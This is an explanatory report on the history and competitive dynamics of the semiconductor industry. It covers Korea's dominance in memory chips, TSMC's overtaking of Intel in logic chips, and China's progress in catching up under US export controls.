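
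Finally, DRAM became a more complicated product. In the early 1990s a chip had to meet about ten technical standards. By the late 1990s a single type, DDR2, had about 330. The leading firm had the most influence over new standards and knew earlier what the next chip would have to do. The added complexity probably did more to keep out new companies than to hold back existing ones, since Hynix and Micron had to meet the same standards and both survived.

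In 2001 one of Samsung's senior engineers left for Hynix, which was nearly bankrupt, and set up Samsung's production system there. Shin, who interviewed the engineer, considers this crucial to Hynix's recovery. If one person could transfer so much of the system, Samsung's lead must have depended on more than knowledge.

### Elpida and the Taiwanese firms

Japanese chipmakers responded by merging their memory businesses. NEC and Hitachi combined theirs in 2000 in a DRAM company that became Elpida, which took over Mitsubishi's in 2003. This replaced three Japanese DRAM makers with one and avoided developing the same chip three times, but Elpida's income remained far below Samsung's. The Japanese government backed a rescue in 2009 after memory prices collapsed, but prices fell again, the yen was strong, and Elpida filed for bankruptcy in February 2012. Micron bought Elpida in 2013, and largely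 as a result, Micron's share of the memory market rose from 12.8% to 21.6%.

Hynix was also formed by a merger, of Hyundai's and LG's chip businesses, and it too nearly failed. Korean banks, several of them under state control, kept it alive in the early 2000s by exchanging its debts for shares. Hynix therefore fared better than Elpida partly because its creditors were willing to wait longer, and partly because of timing. From 2004 Hynix was clearly the second-largest DRAM maker.

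Flash lasted longer in Japan. Kioxia, formerly Toshiba's memory business, had 15% of world flash revenue in the third quarter of 2026, compared with 28% for Samsung and 19% for SK Hynix, according to *3분기 글로벌 낸드 매출 역대 최대⋯삼성전자 1위* (권, 2026).

Taiwan's memory companies had plenty of factories but mostly relied on foreign partners for their technology. Powerchip worked with Elpida, and Nanya with Germany's Qimonda and later with Micron. The Taiwanese firms got each new process only after their partners had it, so they were always a step behind companies that were themselves behind Samsung. They could sell whatever they made in a boom, but when prices collapsed in 2008 they had older technology, higher costs and licence fees to pay. Qimonda became insolvent in January 2009. That year Taiwan's government proposed a single national memory company, but the plan failed because the firms resisted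 it and legislators refused to fund it.

Powerchip turned mainly to making chips for other companies. Nanya, Winbond and Powerchip's successor, PSMC, still make memory, and they do well when the large firms move away from older products. Based on figures in Evertiq's *DRAM revenue jumps 24.5% as cloud giants keep ordering* (2026), the three together had about 3% of the world's DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026, during the biggest memory boom on record.

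### SK Hynix passes Samsung

Samsung eventually lost first place to Hynix, which had become SK Hynix after the SK Group bought it. SK Hynix led in HBM, the stacked memory that AI chips need, and had a close partnership with Nvidia. In the first quarter of 2025 it had 70% of the HBM market and 36% of all DRAM revenue, which put it ahead of Samsung in DRAM for the first time, according to Counterpoint Research's *SK Hynix Takes Top Spot For First Time on Continued HBM Demand* (2025). In the second quarter it passed Samsung in DRAM and flash combined, with sales of 21.8 trillion won against 21.2 trillion, according to SemiMedia's *SK Hynix overtakes Samsung in memory revenue amid AI-driven HBM demand* (2025).

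SK Hynix's lead in DRAM lasted three quarters. Samsung retook first place at the end of 2025, more because of prices than better chips. Ordinary DRAM had become scarce, and Samsung sold relatively more of it. I-Connect007's *Price Rally Drives 4Q25 DRAM Revenue Up 29.4%* reports that Samsung's average price rose about 40% that quarter, while SK Hynix's rose only around 25% because HBM contract prices move less. SK Hynix had overtaken Samsung by specialising in HBM, which now limited its revenue.

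Samsung has since gained on SK Hynix in HBM. Its share of HBM revenue rose from 15% in the second quarter of 2025 to 33% a year later, while SK Hynix's fell from 64% to 50%, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026). For HBM4, the newest generation, Samsung used its latest DRAM process, while its competitors began with the one they already used for the previous generation. The newer process was faster and more power-efficient but risked poor yields, 박 (2026) explains in *삼성전자, 2Q HBM 점유율 21%→33% '껑충'*. Samsung, now a follower in HBM, took the kind of risk it had taken against Toshiba and NEC. It began commercial shipments in February 2026, while SK Hynix had trouble with its chip's data signals and delayed full production until the third quarter.

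Samsung may already be first in HBM. The investment bank Bernstein estimates Samsung's HBM revenue in the third quarter of 2026 at $8.7 billion and SK Hynix's at $7.6 billion (권, 2026, *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석*). The estimate is based on regional export statistics, so an error of a billion dollars would not be surprising. Samsung was more cautious, telling investors in October that its HBM share appeared to have reached its share of DRAM (권, 2026, *삼성전자 "내년 HBM 물량 완판...고객사 추가 공급 요청 지속*). That would be about 38%, which could still leave SK Hynix ahead.

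### One country, two leaders

Korea's lead in memory looks more durable for the country as a whole than for Samsung or SK Hynix alone. The two companies changed places in DRAM revenue between 2021 and 2025, while their combined share moved much less, according to figures from the market research firm TrendForce. The 2021 figures come from The Asia Business Daily's *Samsung Electronics Increases DRAM Market Share to 44% in Q3*, and those for the second and third quarters of 2025 come from the same newspaper's *SK Hynix Maintains Top DRAM Market Share in Q2 This Year* and Evertiq's *Global DRAM revenue jumps 30.9% in 3Q25* (2025).

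| Quarter | Samsung | SK Hynix | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2021 | 44.0% | 27.2% | 71.2% |
| Q2 2025 | 32.7% | 38.7% | 71.4% |
| Q3 2025 | 32.6% | 33.2% | 65.8% |
| Q4 2025 | 36.0% | 32.1% | 68.1% |
| Q3 2026 | 37.8% | 28.7% | 66.5% |

Korea has led in memory since 2002 despite well-funded challenges from Japan and Taiwan, so its lead is durable. When one Korean firm passes the other, a government worried about where its memory comes from gains almost nothing, but Nvidia gains a good deal because it can make the two suppliers compete for its orders.

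Samsung led in DRAM for about 32 years, then lost the lead for nine months. It had more money and larger factories than SK Hynix, but these did not prevent SK Hynix from getting ahead in a new product that suddenly became important.

Having two strong firms has probably made Korea's position safer. When Samsung fell behind in HBM, most of the orders went to another Korean company. But two is a small number, and Korea lost first place for a while when Hynix was in trouble around 2001. Most of the combined share lost recently has also gone to a firm outside the old group, China's CXMT, whose share of DRAM revenue rose from 4% to 10% in the year to the second quarter of 2026.

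## How did Taiwan pass Intel in making the most advanced chips?

Taiwan's memory companies stayed a step behind their foreign partners, but in logic chips, which calculate rather than store data, Taiwan's TSMC overtook every competitor. In 2018 it put a more advanced process into volume production than Intel had, although Intel still had about twice the sales. This came 42 years after Taiwan first licensed chip technology and 31 years after TSMC's founding, far longer than Japan or Korea took to rise in memory.

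### Old technology from RCA

In the early 1970s Taiwan's chip plants did mostly simple work for foreign companies such as Philips and Texas Instruments. The government founded the Industrial Technology Research Institute (ITRI) in 1973 to change that. According to the National Academies' *Taiwan's Industrial Technology Research Institute*, Y.S. Sun, the minister behind ITRI, drew on discussions with Pan Wen-Yuan, an engineer at the American electronics company RCA. Pan then chaired a committee of overseas Chinese researchers, which worked with ITRI to choose RCA as the technology supplier.

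The ten-year contract, signed in 1976, covered chip design, masks, wafer fabrication, packaging, testing and production management, according to ISDP (2025), a Stockholm think tank. Taiwan Insight's *A Short History of Semiconductor Technology in Taiwan* (2024) reports that some officials and engineers objected because they thought the state should create good conditions for innovation and stay out of manufacturing and sales.

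ITRI sent 35 to 40 people to RCA for six to twelve months, and RCA, which was short of money, taught them willingly. ITRI opened a small demonstration factory in 1977. By December its yield had reached 81%, the same as at RCA's own factory, according to Business Next.

The engineers had copied RCA's process successfully, but it was not the most advanced. Its features were 7.5 microns wide (a micron is 1,000 nanometres). Intel had made its first microprocessor with 10-micron features in 1971 and a later one with 6-micron features in 1974, so Taiwan began three to six years behind.

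ITRI turned the project into a company, UMC, in 1980. UMC made older chips for low-power electronics while the leading chipmakers advanced. When TSMC opened in 1987, its first process was at 3 microns, which Intel had used for a processor in 1978. Taiwan's lag had grown to about nine years despite a decade of competent work.

### A factory with no chips of its own

Taiwan first tried to close this gap with a programme to develop very large-scale chips, as Japan had done. Morris Chang, who had spent 25 years at Texas Instruments, was then ITRI's president. Asterisk's *The Institute Behind Taiwan's Chip Dominance* explains that he doubted Taiwan could develop such chips and compete globally, but thought it could manufacture them for other companies that developed them. He turned the programme into TSMC. Philips supplied capital and its existing technology, and ITRI supplied the workforce.

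Some Japanese chipmakers also took contract work, but they asked for detailed knowledge of the chips they made, and designers feared the chipmakers would steal their ideas. TSMC's charter barred it from designing or selling chips under its own name, as Negrine and colleagues point out, so it could credibly promise never to compete with its customers.

A foundry also has an economic advantage over a firm that makes only its own chips, because pooling demand from many designers steadies its orders and so can keep its expensive machines busier. Suppose 16 customers of equal size have orders that each vary independently by 40% from year to year. The percentage variation in their combined orders falls with the square root of the number of customers, so the total varies by 40% ÷ √16, or 10%. The real benefit is smaller, since a recession reduces most customers' orders at once.

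Pooling also spreads the cost of developing a process. If a new process costs $4 billion to develop, it adds $8,000 to the cost of each wafer for a firm that makes 500,000 of them, but only $2,000 for a foundry that makes two million. The foundry can also look for the causes of defects in four times as many wafers, so its yield should rise sooner.

How long this advantage lasts depends on whether experience carries over from one generation to the next. If it didn't, followers would start level with the leader on each new process. Pinelopi Koujianou Goldberg, an economist at Yale University, wrote in the Taipei Times that she and her colleagues found that learning belonged more to the firm than to the process node. A foundry's experience with one generation therefore helps it with the next. They also found that a good deal of learning crosses borders, partly because customers work closely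 with the factories that make their chips.

Intel helped train TSMC early on. According to Chang, Intel inspected TSMC's factory in the late 1980s, asked for more than 200 improvements, and then became a customer.

### From nine years behind to three years ahead

The table compares Intel with TSMC, and with ITRI in the first row. Intel's 10 nm process had about the same transistor density as TSMC's 7 nm process, so the last two rows pair processes by density rather than name.

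| Taiwan's process | In production | Intel's equivalent | Taiwan's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.5 microns | 1977 | 1971–74 | 3 to 6 years behind |
| 3 microns | 1987 | 1978 | about 9 years behind |
| 90 nm | late 2004 | early 2004 | less than a year behind |
| 16 nm | 2015 | late 2014 (14 nm) | about a year behind |
| 7 nm | 2018 | 2019 (10 nm) | about a year ahead |
| 5 nm | 2020 | 2023 (Intel 4) | about 3 years ahead |

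The figures for 2004 and 2015 make TSMC look closer to Intel than it was. Intel changed the material of its transistors' gates in 2007, and TSMC followed about four years later. Intel began making three-dimensional transistors in 2012, and TSMC followed about three years later. In the 2000s, TSMC could print features nearly as small as Intel's, but its transistors lagged in quality.

TSMC had still done much better than UMC, which came from the same institute and, by the late 1990s, also worked as a foundry. As late as 2003, the National Research Council's *The Taiwanese Approach* described both companies as world leaders in their specialties. One difference was how they developed copper wiring, which the industry adopted around 2000. UMC, like Taiwan's memory companies, relied on a partner, in this case IBM, while TSMC developed its own copper process and had it working sooner.

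TSMC then invested heavily during a slump, as Samsung had done. Chang returned as chief executive in 2009, during the financial crisis, and capital spending rose from $2.7 billion that year to $5.9 billion in 2010. The new factories were ready when smartphone makers needed them.

Before the iPhone launched in 2007, Apple asked Intel to make the phone's processor. Paul Otellini, then Intel's chief executive, later said he refused because Apple's price was below Intel's forecast of its costs. The forecast proved wrong, and sales were about 100 times what anyone had expected. By 2018 the world was buying about 1.4 billion smartphones a year and only 260 million personal computers. Most phone processors came from companies that designed chips but had no factories, such as Qualcomm and MediaTek. Apple moved to TSMC in 2014 and wanted a better chip every autumn.

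Smartphones can't fully explain TSMC's lead, because Samsung made Apple's early processors as well as its own and did not become the leader in logic chips. Samsung also sold phones that competed with the iPhone, which gave Apple a reason to switch suppliers. TSMC had the volume and did not compete with its customers.

### What Intel got wrong

Intel planned to introduce its 10 nm process in about 2016 but did not make chips with it in volume until 2019. It was trying to fit 2.7 times as many transistors into the same area, a very large step, while also introducing new wiring materials and a new transistor layout.

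To print such fine patterns with the older deep ultraviolet (DUV) light, Intel relied on multipatterning, which means printing one layer in several exposures. Each extra exposure adds cost and another chance of misalignment, and for years Intel's yields were too low for volume production.

Intel's late adoption of EUV, which many accounts blame for its loss of the lead, helps to explain why it stayed behind TSMC but not why it fell behind in 2018. TSMC's first 7 nm process used DUV and multipatterning, as Intel's 10 nm process did. TSMC added EUV in 2019 and used it widely at 5 nm in 2020, while Intel's first EUV process reached volume only in 2023. Intel had invested in ASML in 2012 to speed up EUV's development. It correctly judged that EUV would not be ready in time for 10 nm, but then waited too long to adopt it.

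Intel had plenty of money. In 2018 it spent $13.5 billion on research and development, compared with about $2.9 billion at TSMC, though Intel's figure includes the cost of designing its own chips. Intel also spent about $15 billion on plant and equipment, compared with $10.5 billion at TSMC.

If Intel had kept to its schedule, it would have been about two years ahead of TSMC's 7 nm process. Its three-year delay was enough to turn that lead into a deficit, which largely explains why TSMC passed Intel when it did. But Intel could have had the same delay and stayed ahead if TSMC had advanced more slowly. TSMC brought out 16, 10, 7 and 5 nm processes between 2015 and 2020 without a serious delay. It took smaller steps and had customers ready to pay for each one.

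*Silicon Triangle* (Diamond, Ellis and Schell, 2023) reports that the US share of world chip production fell from 37% in 1999 to 12%. Most of that decline took place while Intel still had the best manufacturing process.

### From about 25 firms to three

As TSMC caught up, most other companies stopped trying. Approximate counts of the firms making logic chips at each generation show how quickly they left:

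| Process node | First volume production | Firms |
|---|---|---|
| 130 nm | 2001 | about 25 |
| 65 nm | 2006 | about 15 |
| 32/28 nm | 2010–11 | fewer than 10 |
| 16/14 nm | 2014–15 | 4 at first |
| 10/7 nm | 2017–19 | 3 |

The counts depend on how late a firm can reach a manufacturing generation and still be included. The four firms counted at 16/14 nm were Intel, Samsung, TSMC and GlobalFoundries, but UMC and China's SMIC later produced small volumes too.

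GlobalFoundries began as the factories of AMD, Intel's main rival in processors, and was owned by Abu Dhabi's state investment fund. In August 2018 it abandoned its 7 nm process, although it had already installed EUV machines. It judged that too few customers would pay for the process to justify billions more in investment, and AMD moved its 7 nm orders to TSMC. At about the same time, UMC stopped pursuing smaller nodes. Both companies survived and still make older kinds of chips.

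The cost of developing a process hardly depends on how many customers want it, so with each generation a firm needs a larger share of the market to break even. Suppose a firm needs $6 billion in sales to cover its costs. A $60 billion market then has room for ten such firms. If the required sales rise to $20 billion while the market grows to $80 billion, there is room for only four. AMD's move also made the next exit more likely, because customers left behind by a departing firm added to the volume of a surviving one, usually TSMC.

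### Three attempts to catch TSMC

TSMC began producing 2 nm chips in volume at the end of 2025. By the summer of 2026 it was making them steadily for Apple, according to 环球网's *研发卡壳，日本"芯片国家队"推迟出货* (2026), a Chinese account of reporting by Japan's Nikkei newspaper. Intel, Samsung and a new Japanese company, Rapidus, are trying to match TSMC.

Intel is the closest to TSMC by date. Its 18A process, named for 18 ångströms, or 1.8 nm, went into its own laptop processors at almost the same time as TSMC began 2 nm production. But 18A fits fewer transistors into each square millimetre, and nearly all of its output has been Intel's own chips. In July, *Intel 18A wafer-to-wafer yield issues fixed, report claims* (Shilov, 2026) relayed a report that output had reached 15,000 wafers a month at both sites.

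On 18 November 2026 Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, announced the first outside customer for the company's 18A process. The unnamed customer will use an improved version, 18A-P, which has been in risk production (small batches made to prove that the process works) since June. The Japanese designer Socionext had already agreed in August to develop chips on 18A-P, and Intel did not explain how the new deal differs from that one (Stan, 2026, *Intel signs its first outside 18A customer*). Microsoft has also agreed to use Intel's packaging for some of its own chips under a separate contract, according to 박 (2026), in *인텔, 18A-P 첫 외부 고객 확보…파운드리 재건 신호탄?*.

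Tan put the yield of 18A at 70%, but *Intel signs first outside customer for its 18A chip process* (Rojas, 2026) notes that he did not specify which measure he meant. Yield depends heavily on the size of the chip. If 70% of chips with an area of one square centimetre work, and defects fall at random, the chance that a large AI processor of eight square centimetres has no defects is 0.7 multiplied by itself eight times, or about 6%. Designers include spare circuits so that they can sell many imperfect chips, but a yield that suits a laptop processor may still be far too low for an AI chip.

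Intel's finance chief, David Zinsner, admitted in June that 18A was late partly because Intel had tried to advance too far in one step, according to TechNews 科技新報's *英特爾承認太快推 Intel 18A 超出能力範圍，但 Intel 14A 因此得益進度順利* (2026). Intel had made the same mistake with its 10 nm process, and with the 64K memory chip more than thirty years before that. Zinsner added that the next process, 14A, had better performance and yield than 18A did at the same stage. In Tom's Hardware's *Intel 14A defect density is dropping faster than the company expected*, he compares its progress with that of 22 nm, which Intel used when it led the industry in 2012. This is encouraging, but the claims are Intel's own, and 14A is not yet in volume production.

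Samsung's experience shows that being first can matter little. The company announced production of 3 nm chips in June 2022, six months before TSMC, and was the first to use a new transistor design at that node. But its yields were poor, and the large customers went to TSMC. Tesla is now an important customer for Samsung's 2 nm process, having signed a $16.5 billion contract for AI chips from Samsung's factory in Taylor, Texas (Farooqui, 2026, *Push to make Tesla chips sees Samsung's Texas fab begin production early*).

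Samsung finished its version of Tesla's AI5 chip in July, according to *Samsung Taylor fab enters production phase for Tesla's AI5 chip* (Nam, 2026). Broadcom, a large chip designer, may also order 2 nm chips from Samsung. *Samsung's US 2nm ramp faces no room for error* (Liang, 2026) argues that those orders will depend on yields and stable output at Samsung's Taylor factory. Samsung has not published a yield for the factory.

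Rapidus has the furthest to go. Eight Japanese companies, including Toyota, Sony and SoftBank, founded it in 2022, when Japan's own logic factories were at about 40 nm, to make 2 nm chips by 2027. The government has provided $15 billion, according to 凤凰网科技's *日本Rapidus因AI拉高客户要求推迟尖端芯片量产* (2026). Negrine and colleagues say the project could cost $33 billion and has attracted little private investment so far. *Rapidus fab roadmap examined* (James, 2026) found that by July 2026 Rapidus had a prototype transistor and 60 potential customers, none of whom had committed to buying in volume.

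In November Rapidus was reportedly struggling to make working SRAM, the fast memory built into almost every processor (Shilov, 2026, *Rapidus reportedly struggles to produce working SRAM on its 2nm node*). On 3 December it postponed its high-performance AI chips to the financial year ending in March 2029 or later. It still plans to start making simpler 2 nm chips, for products such as cars and robots, by March 2028. The company says customers now want more demanding chips, so it must rework the design kit, the set of rules and data that customers need to design for its process. Nikkei also reports unsolved production problems, so customers' demands are probably only part of the reason for the delay.

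Even if Rapidus keeps to the new schedule, its AI chips will arrive more than two years after TSMC's first 2 nm chips. TSMC plans to begin its next full generation in 2028, so Rapidus risks repeating the mistake of Japan's early memory makers, who aimed to match the chip the leader was making when they started. Its task is also harder than ITRI's was, because RCA had a working factory whose yield ITRI could match, while Rapidus licensed its transistor technology from IBM, which no longer makes chips in volume.

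TSMC's lead has been durable, lasting eight years against rivals with tens of billions of dollars to spend. Its high sales volume sustains that lead by paying for the next process, as Intel's did for about 25 years. Intel then lost first place because one process was three years late, even though it was spending more than TSMC. TSMC's rivals have had no similar chance to overtake it, because its 5, 3 and 2 nm processes all arrived roughly on time.

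## How far has China caught up in making chips?

China's largest foundry, SMIC, has been trying to catch up with TSMC since 2000. Its best process in late 2025 packed transistors about as densely as one that TSMC introduced in 2020. Chinese firms are much closer to the leaders in flash memory, and they already supply about 30% of the world's older types of chips.

### Projects 908 and 909

Chinese planners have promoted chipmaking since the 1950s, according to *Chinese Semiconductor Industrial Policy* (VerWey, 2019). In 1990 they began Project 908, an attempt to build a modern factory in Wuxi that would make chips with features of about 1 micron, a size Intel had first used in 1989. Officials spent years approving the money and agreeing terms with an American technology supplier, and the factory did not start production until about 1997. By then Intel was moving to 0.25 microns. Like the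 Japanese in the early 1970s, the planners had aimed at the chip the leaders were already making, and slow decisions put them several more years behind.

Project 909 moved much faster. A new state company, Hua Hong, formed a $1.2 billion joint venture with Japan's NEC, and in 1999 its Shanghai factory began making 64M DRAM on a 0.35-micron process. Intel had reached 0.35 microns in 1995, so the lag was about four years instead of eight, but the process belonged to NEC. When memory prices collapsed in 2001, the venture lost heavily and turned to foundry work. The project's planners had wanted a memory maker, but Hua Hong survived as a foundry and is now China's second largest.

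### Engineers from TSMC and Samsung

SMIC relied more on experienced people than on a single foreign partner. Its founder, Richard Chang, worked at Texas Instruments for about 20 years before starting a chip company in Taiwan. When TSMC bought that company, he and many of his employees moved to Shanghai, according to Asia Business Daily's *China's No.1 Foundry, Global 5th SMIC*. South China Morning Post's *China’s chip champion* adds that SMIC recruited many more engineers and managers in Taiwan, with TSMC as a main target.

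TSMC sued SMIC for taking its trade secrets. In November 2009 a California jury found against SMIC, which agreed to pay $200 million and give TSMC about 8% of its shares. Chang stepped down that month.

The most important recruit, the transistor specialist Liang Mong-song, came later. He left TSMC in 2009 and went to Samsung, which then began making 14 nm chips slightly before TSMC had its 16 nm process in volume production. TSMC sued him, and Taiwanese courts barred him from working for Samsung until the end of 2015. In October 2017 he became co-chief executive of SMIC, which reached 14 nm two years later and was making small numbers of 7 nm chips by 2021.

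Liang offered to resign in December 2020 but stayed. He wrote to the board that his team had done in three years what would take most companies ten. He had a strong incentive to say so, and SMIC had started on 14 nm before he arrived, but its progress did speed up after 2017.

Memory know-how has also reached China from abroad. In 2025 a Seoul court convicted a former Samsung manager of passing a DRAM process to CXMT, China's main DRAM maker.

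### The Big Fund

The National Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, usually called the Big Fund, invests state money in chip companies. Its first phase, in 2014, had 139 billion yuan, which went mainly into factories. *The Fab*, an online book, lists the memory maker YMTC, SMIC's Beijing factory and Hua Hong as the largest recipients. It also cites an official's estimate that each yuan drew in about five more from local governments and private investors.

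The plan behind the fund called for 28 nm production by 2015, 14 nm by 2020, and parity with the world's leaders in the main parts of the industry by 2030. SMIC met the first two targets.

The second phase, in 2019, had 204 billion yuan. It was supposed to give more support to suppliers of machines and materials, but much of the money again went to factories. In 2020 two state funds put $2 billion into SMIC, which raised another $6.62 billion by selling shares in Shanghai, according to Surf Wiki.

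The fund's third phase, launched in 2024, has 344 billion yuan ($47 billion) to build up the domestic supply chain. Officials have spent it slowly because they are still cautious after corruption scandals there, according to *Innovation under Pressure* (2026), an article in *American Affairs*. It is too early to judge the results.

In 2019 VerWey predicted that China's plans would fall short because the country had too few skilled people and faced strong competition. He was right about the broadest target, the Made in China 2025 plan's goal of 70% self-sufficiency in chips by 2025, which China missed by a wide margin. Huawei, the country's leading chip designer, now hopes to reach about 70% by 2028. VerWey was less accurate about the shortage of skilled people, since SMIC had already hired some of the best in the industry.

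### Export controls since 2019

The controls began with one company and spread to the whole industry:

| Date | Measure |
|---|---|
| May 2019 | The United States puts Huawei on its Entity List, so suppliers need a licence to sell it American technology |
| 2019 | The Netherlands declines to renew ASML's licence to ship an EUV machine to SMIC |
| 2020 | American rules force TSMC to stop making Huawei's chips; Washington lists SMIC in December |
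| October 2022 | The United States restricts advanced AI chips, and machines for making logic chips at 16/14 nm or below, DRAM at 18 nm or below, and flash with 128 layers or more |
| December 2022 | Washington lists YMTC |
| July–September 2023 | Japan restricts 23 types of chipmaking equipment; the Netherlands requires licences for ASML's better DUV machines |
| October 2023 | The United States restricts the weaker AI chips that Nvidia had designed to meet the 2022 limits |
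| December 2024 | The United States restricts HBM and more chipmaking machines |
| April–August 2025 | Washington blocks Nvidia's H20 chip, then allows it in return for 15% of the revenue |
| December 2025–January 2026 | Washington agrees to allow Nvidia's more powerful H200, case by case |

The American and Dutch rules came almost a year apart, which gave Chinese companies time to buy machines. *Innovation under Pressure* estimates that SMIC has enough ASML DUV machines to process about 70,000 wafers a month at 7 nm and below. Some measures were also short-lived. In 2025, for example, the United States restricted chip design software but lifted the restrictions less than two months later.

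Congress is now considering a much broader bill, the MATCH Act. The version in U.S. Congress' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026) would cover every immersion DUV machine, whatever its performance. These machines put water between the lens and the wafer to print finer patterns, and SMIC uses them for its best chips. The bill would also stop suppliers from servicing machines that SMIC, CXMT, YMTC, Huawei and Hua Hong already own. Allied governments would have 150 days to adopt the same controls before the United States applied its own to their companies. The law would expire after five years.

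The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on 22 April, and its supporters then tried to attach it to the annual defence bill. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed a group of chip measures for the defence bill on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). The group includes the AI Overwatch Act, which would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026).

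As of 8 December 2026, Congress had not passed the MATCH Act. Senator Ruben Gallego considers it too broad and has said it may be delayed until 2027 (IO+, 2026, *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027*), in which case the new Congress would need a new bill. The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, has said he would ask Washington not to enforce the law if it passed (Stan, 2026, *Dutch minister says US chip curbs bill puts Europe at a disadvantage*). China provides about a fifth of ASML's sales, and JPMorgan estimates that the proposed controls could cut ASML's 2028 revenue by 10% (葉, 2026, *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝*).

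### SMIC's lag behind TSMC

The table shows when each company reached volume production. SMIC calls its three most recent processes N+1, N+2 and N+3. The last row pairs N+3 with N6, the TSMC process closest to it in density.

| Process | TSMC | SMIC | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 nm | 2011 | 2015 | about 4 years |
| 16/14 nm | 2015 | 2019 | about 4 years |
| 7 nm | 2018 | 2021 (N+1, small numbers); 2023 (N+2, phones) | 3 to 5 years |
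| N6 / N+3 | 2020 | 2025 | about 5 years |

The first row understates SMIC's lag, because SMIC's 28 nm process of 2015 was the simpler of two kinds that TSMC offered. The 2021 date probably understates it too, since the first N+1 chip that analysts found was for mining bitcoin, which needs only a small, repetitive chip. SMIC's lag therefore probably shrank a little after Liang arrived, and it has grown since. CEIAS's *Where China’s AI chip supply chain stands in 2026* (2026) gives a similar lag of three to five years.

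SMIC has released a new process every two years since 2019, about as often as TSMC, but the improvements from one process to the next have become small. Ahmad and Wagner (2026), in *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?*, took apart Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone processor, which is made on N+3, and found that the basic circuit cell was 9.5% smaller in each direction than on N+2. Each cell takes up 0.905 × 0.905, or 82%, of its former area, so about 22% more cells fit on a chip of the same size.

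Epoch AI estimates that SMIC's N+3 process fits 113 million transistors per square millimetre, while TSMC's N3P, the process used for Nvidia's Rubin chips, fits about twice as many, 224 million. It expects the ratio to stay about the same until 2030, but the lag in years could still grow a lot. Huawei's AI chip for late 2028 will probably use SMIC's next process, N+4. Ahmad and Wagner estimate that N+4 could reach 138 million, matching TSMC's 5 nm process from 2020. If N+4 doesn't reach volume production until 2028, SMIC will be eight years behind TSMC.

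TSMC's A16 process, which Nvidia is expected to use in 2028, should have more than 250 million transistors per square millimetre. That would be about 1.8 times SMIC's density, a slightly smaller ratio than today's, even though SMIC's lag would have grown from five years to eight. This can happen because TSMC's density is rising slowly, by about 8% a year between 2020 and 2028 on these figures.

Hutcheson (2025), in *Huawei announces 5nm*, was much more optimistic. He forecast that Huawei would catch up with the West by 2031 if it kept gaining a quarter of a year on each process and brought out a new one every seven quarters. But at that pace Huawei would bring out only three or four new processes by 2031 and gain less than one year. Its best chip in late 2025 also fell short of the 5 nm capability he credited the company with.

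### Is N+3 a 7 nm or a 5 nm process?

Companies use names such as "5 nm" for processes that differ in density. Chen's *Kirin 9030* relays a report, made before anyone had taken the chip apart, that called N+3 a 5 nm-class process. The report put N+3's density at about 125 million transistors per square millimetre and compared the process with an early 5 nm one from Samsung, which was less dense than TSMC's 5 nm process.

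Measurements showed a lower density. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) describes N+3 as an improved 7 nm process that is significantly less dense than the 5 nm processes of TSMC and Samsung. Ahmad and Wagner measured 113.4 million transistors per square millimetre, compared with 107.7 million for TSMC's N6, which is also an improved 7 nm process. N+3 is therefore better described as a 7 nm process, though at the dense end of that class.

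SMIC's N+3 process is 38% less dense than the densest version of Intel's 18A, even though SMIC's narrowest wires are closer together. The narrowest wires repeat every 32.5 nm on the Kirin 9030 and every 36 nm on Intel's 18A laptop processors. These wires only connect transistors inside a cell, and Intel can space them more loosely because it supplies power from the back of the chip, which leaves more room for signals on the front.

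SMIC prints such fine features without EUV by using quadruple patterning, a form of multipatterning. It prints guide lines, coats their sides with a thin film, and removes the lines, leaving two thin walls of film for each line. It then repeats the process using the walls as guide lines, which turns each pair into four. Ahmad and Wagner infer that SMIC starts with guide lines 128 nm apart and ends with transistor fins, the thin ridges that carry current, about 32 nm apart.

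Huawei's Kirin 9030 Pro performs like a chip from a flagship Android phone three years older. One of Apple's low-power processor cores does 20% more work than Huawei's fastest core while using 1 watt instead of 4.5, so it does more than five times as much work per watt. Part of this gap comes from Huawei's designs and the rest from SMIC's manufacturing process.

Large chips are harder for SMIC to make, and TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) predicts low yields on them. If defects fall at random and 70% of Kirin 9030 chips work, at about 140 square millimetres each, then only about 18% of 665-square-millimetre AI dies would have no defects, compared with 36% of 400-square-millimetre dies. Huawei cut the dies in its AI chips from about 665 to 400 square millimetres when it began to rely more on SMIC, and Epoch AI thinks yield was the likely reason.

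### DRAM and flash memory

CXMT began in 2016 and drew on technology from the bankrupt German firm Qimonda. It sold its first DRAM in 2019, using a process it described as 19 nm, three years after Samsung had entered that class. Its current process, G4, is about as dense as 1z, the generation the leaders introduced in 2019. CXMT was selling G4 chips by early 2025, which implies a lag of about five years, though CEIAS puts it at three to four. By either estimate, CXMT has not clearly narrowed the technology gap. In HBM, Chinese firms are two generations behind.

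Its share of DRAM revenue has grown much faster, more than doubling in the year to the second quarter of 2026. The AI boom helped, because the three leading firms moved production to HBM, which left ordinary DRAM scarce. But CXMT's chips are also good enough for Huawei's best phone, where Ahmad and Wagner found them alongside Samsung's.

YMTC has done better in flash. Flash makers raise capacity mainly by stacking more layers of memory cells, so they need good etching machines more than very fine lithography. YMTC began making 64-layer chips in 2019, more than two years after Samsung. By late 2022 it was selling 232-layer chips, months after Micron introduced the first. It then lost access to American machines, but by early 2025 it had a chip with about 270 layers, roughly a year after Samsung's 286. Its lag was therefore shorter in 2025 than in 2019, but longer than in 2022.

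### Older chips

Cars, household appliances and industrial machines mostly use older chips, usually defined as 28 nm and above. The research firm Rhodium Group estimates that China has about 30% of the market for these chips, as cited in DW's *China's chip ambitions shake up global tech industry* (2026). How many years China lags matters little in this market, because Chinese foundries can already make most of these chips and firms compete mainly on price.

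SMIC had record revenue of $9.3 billion in 2025, and Hua Hong's factories ran at 106% of their rated capacity. John Lee, a consultant quoted by DW, expects China's expansion to push down prices worldwide. The American controls may have encouraged this expansion by closing off more advanced production while leaving Chinese companies free to buy most of the machines for older chips.

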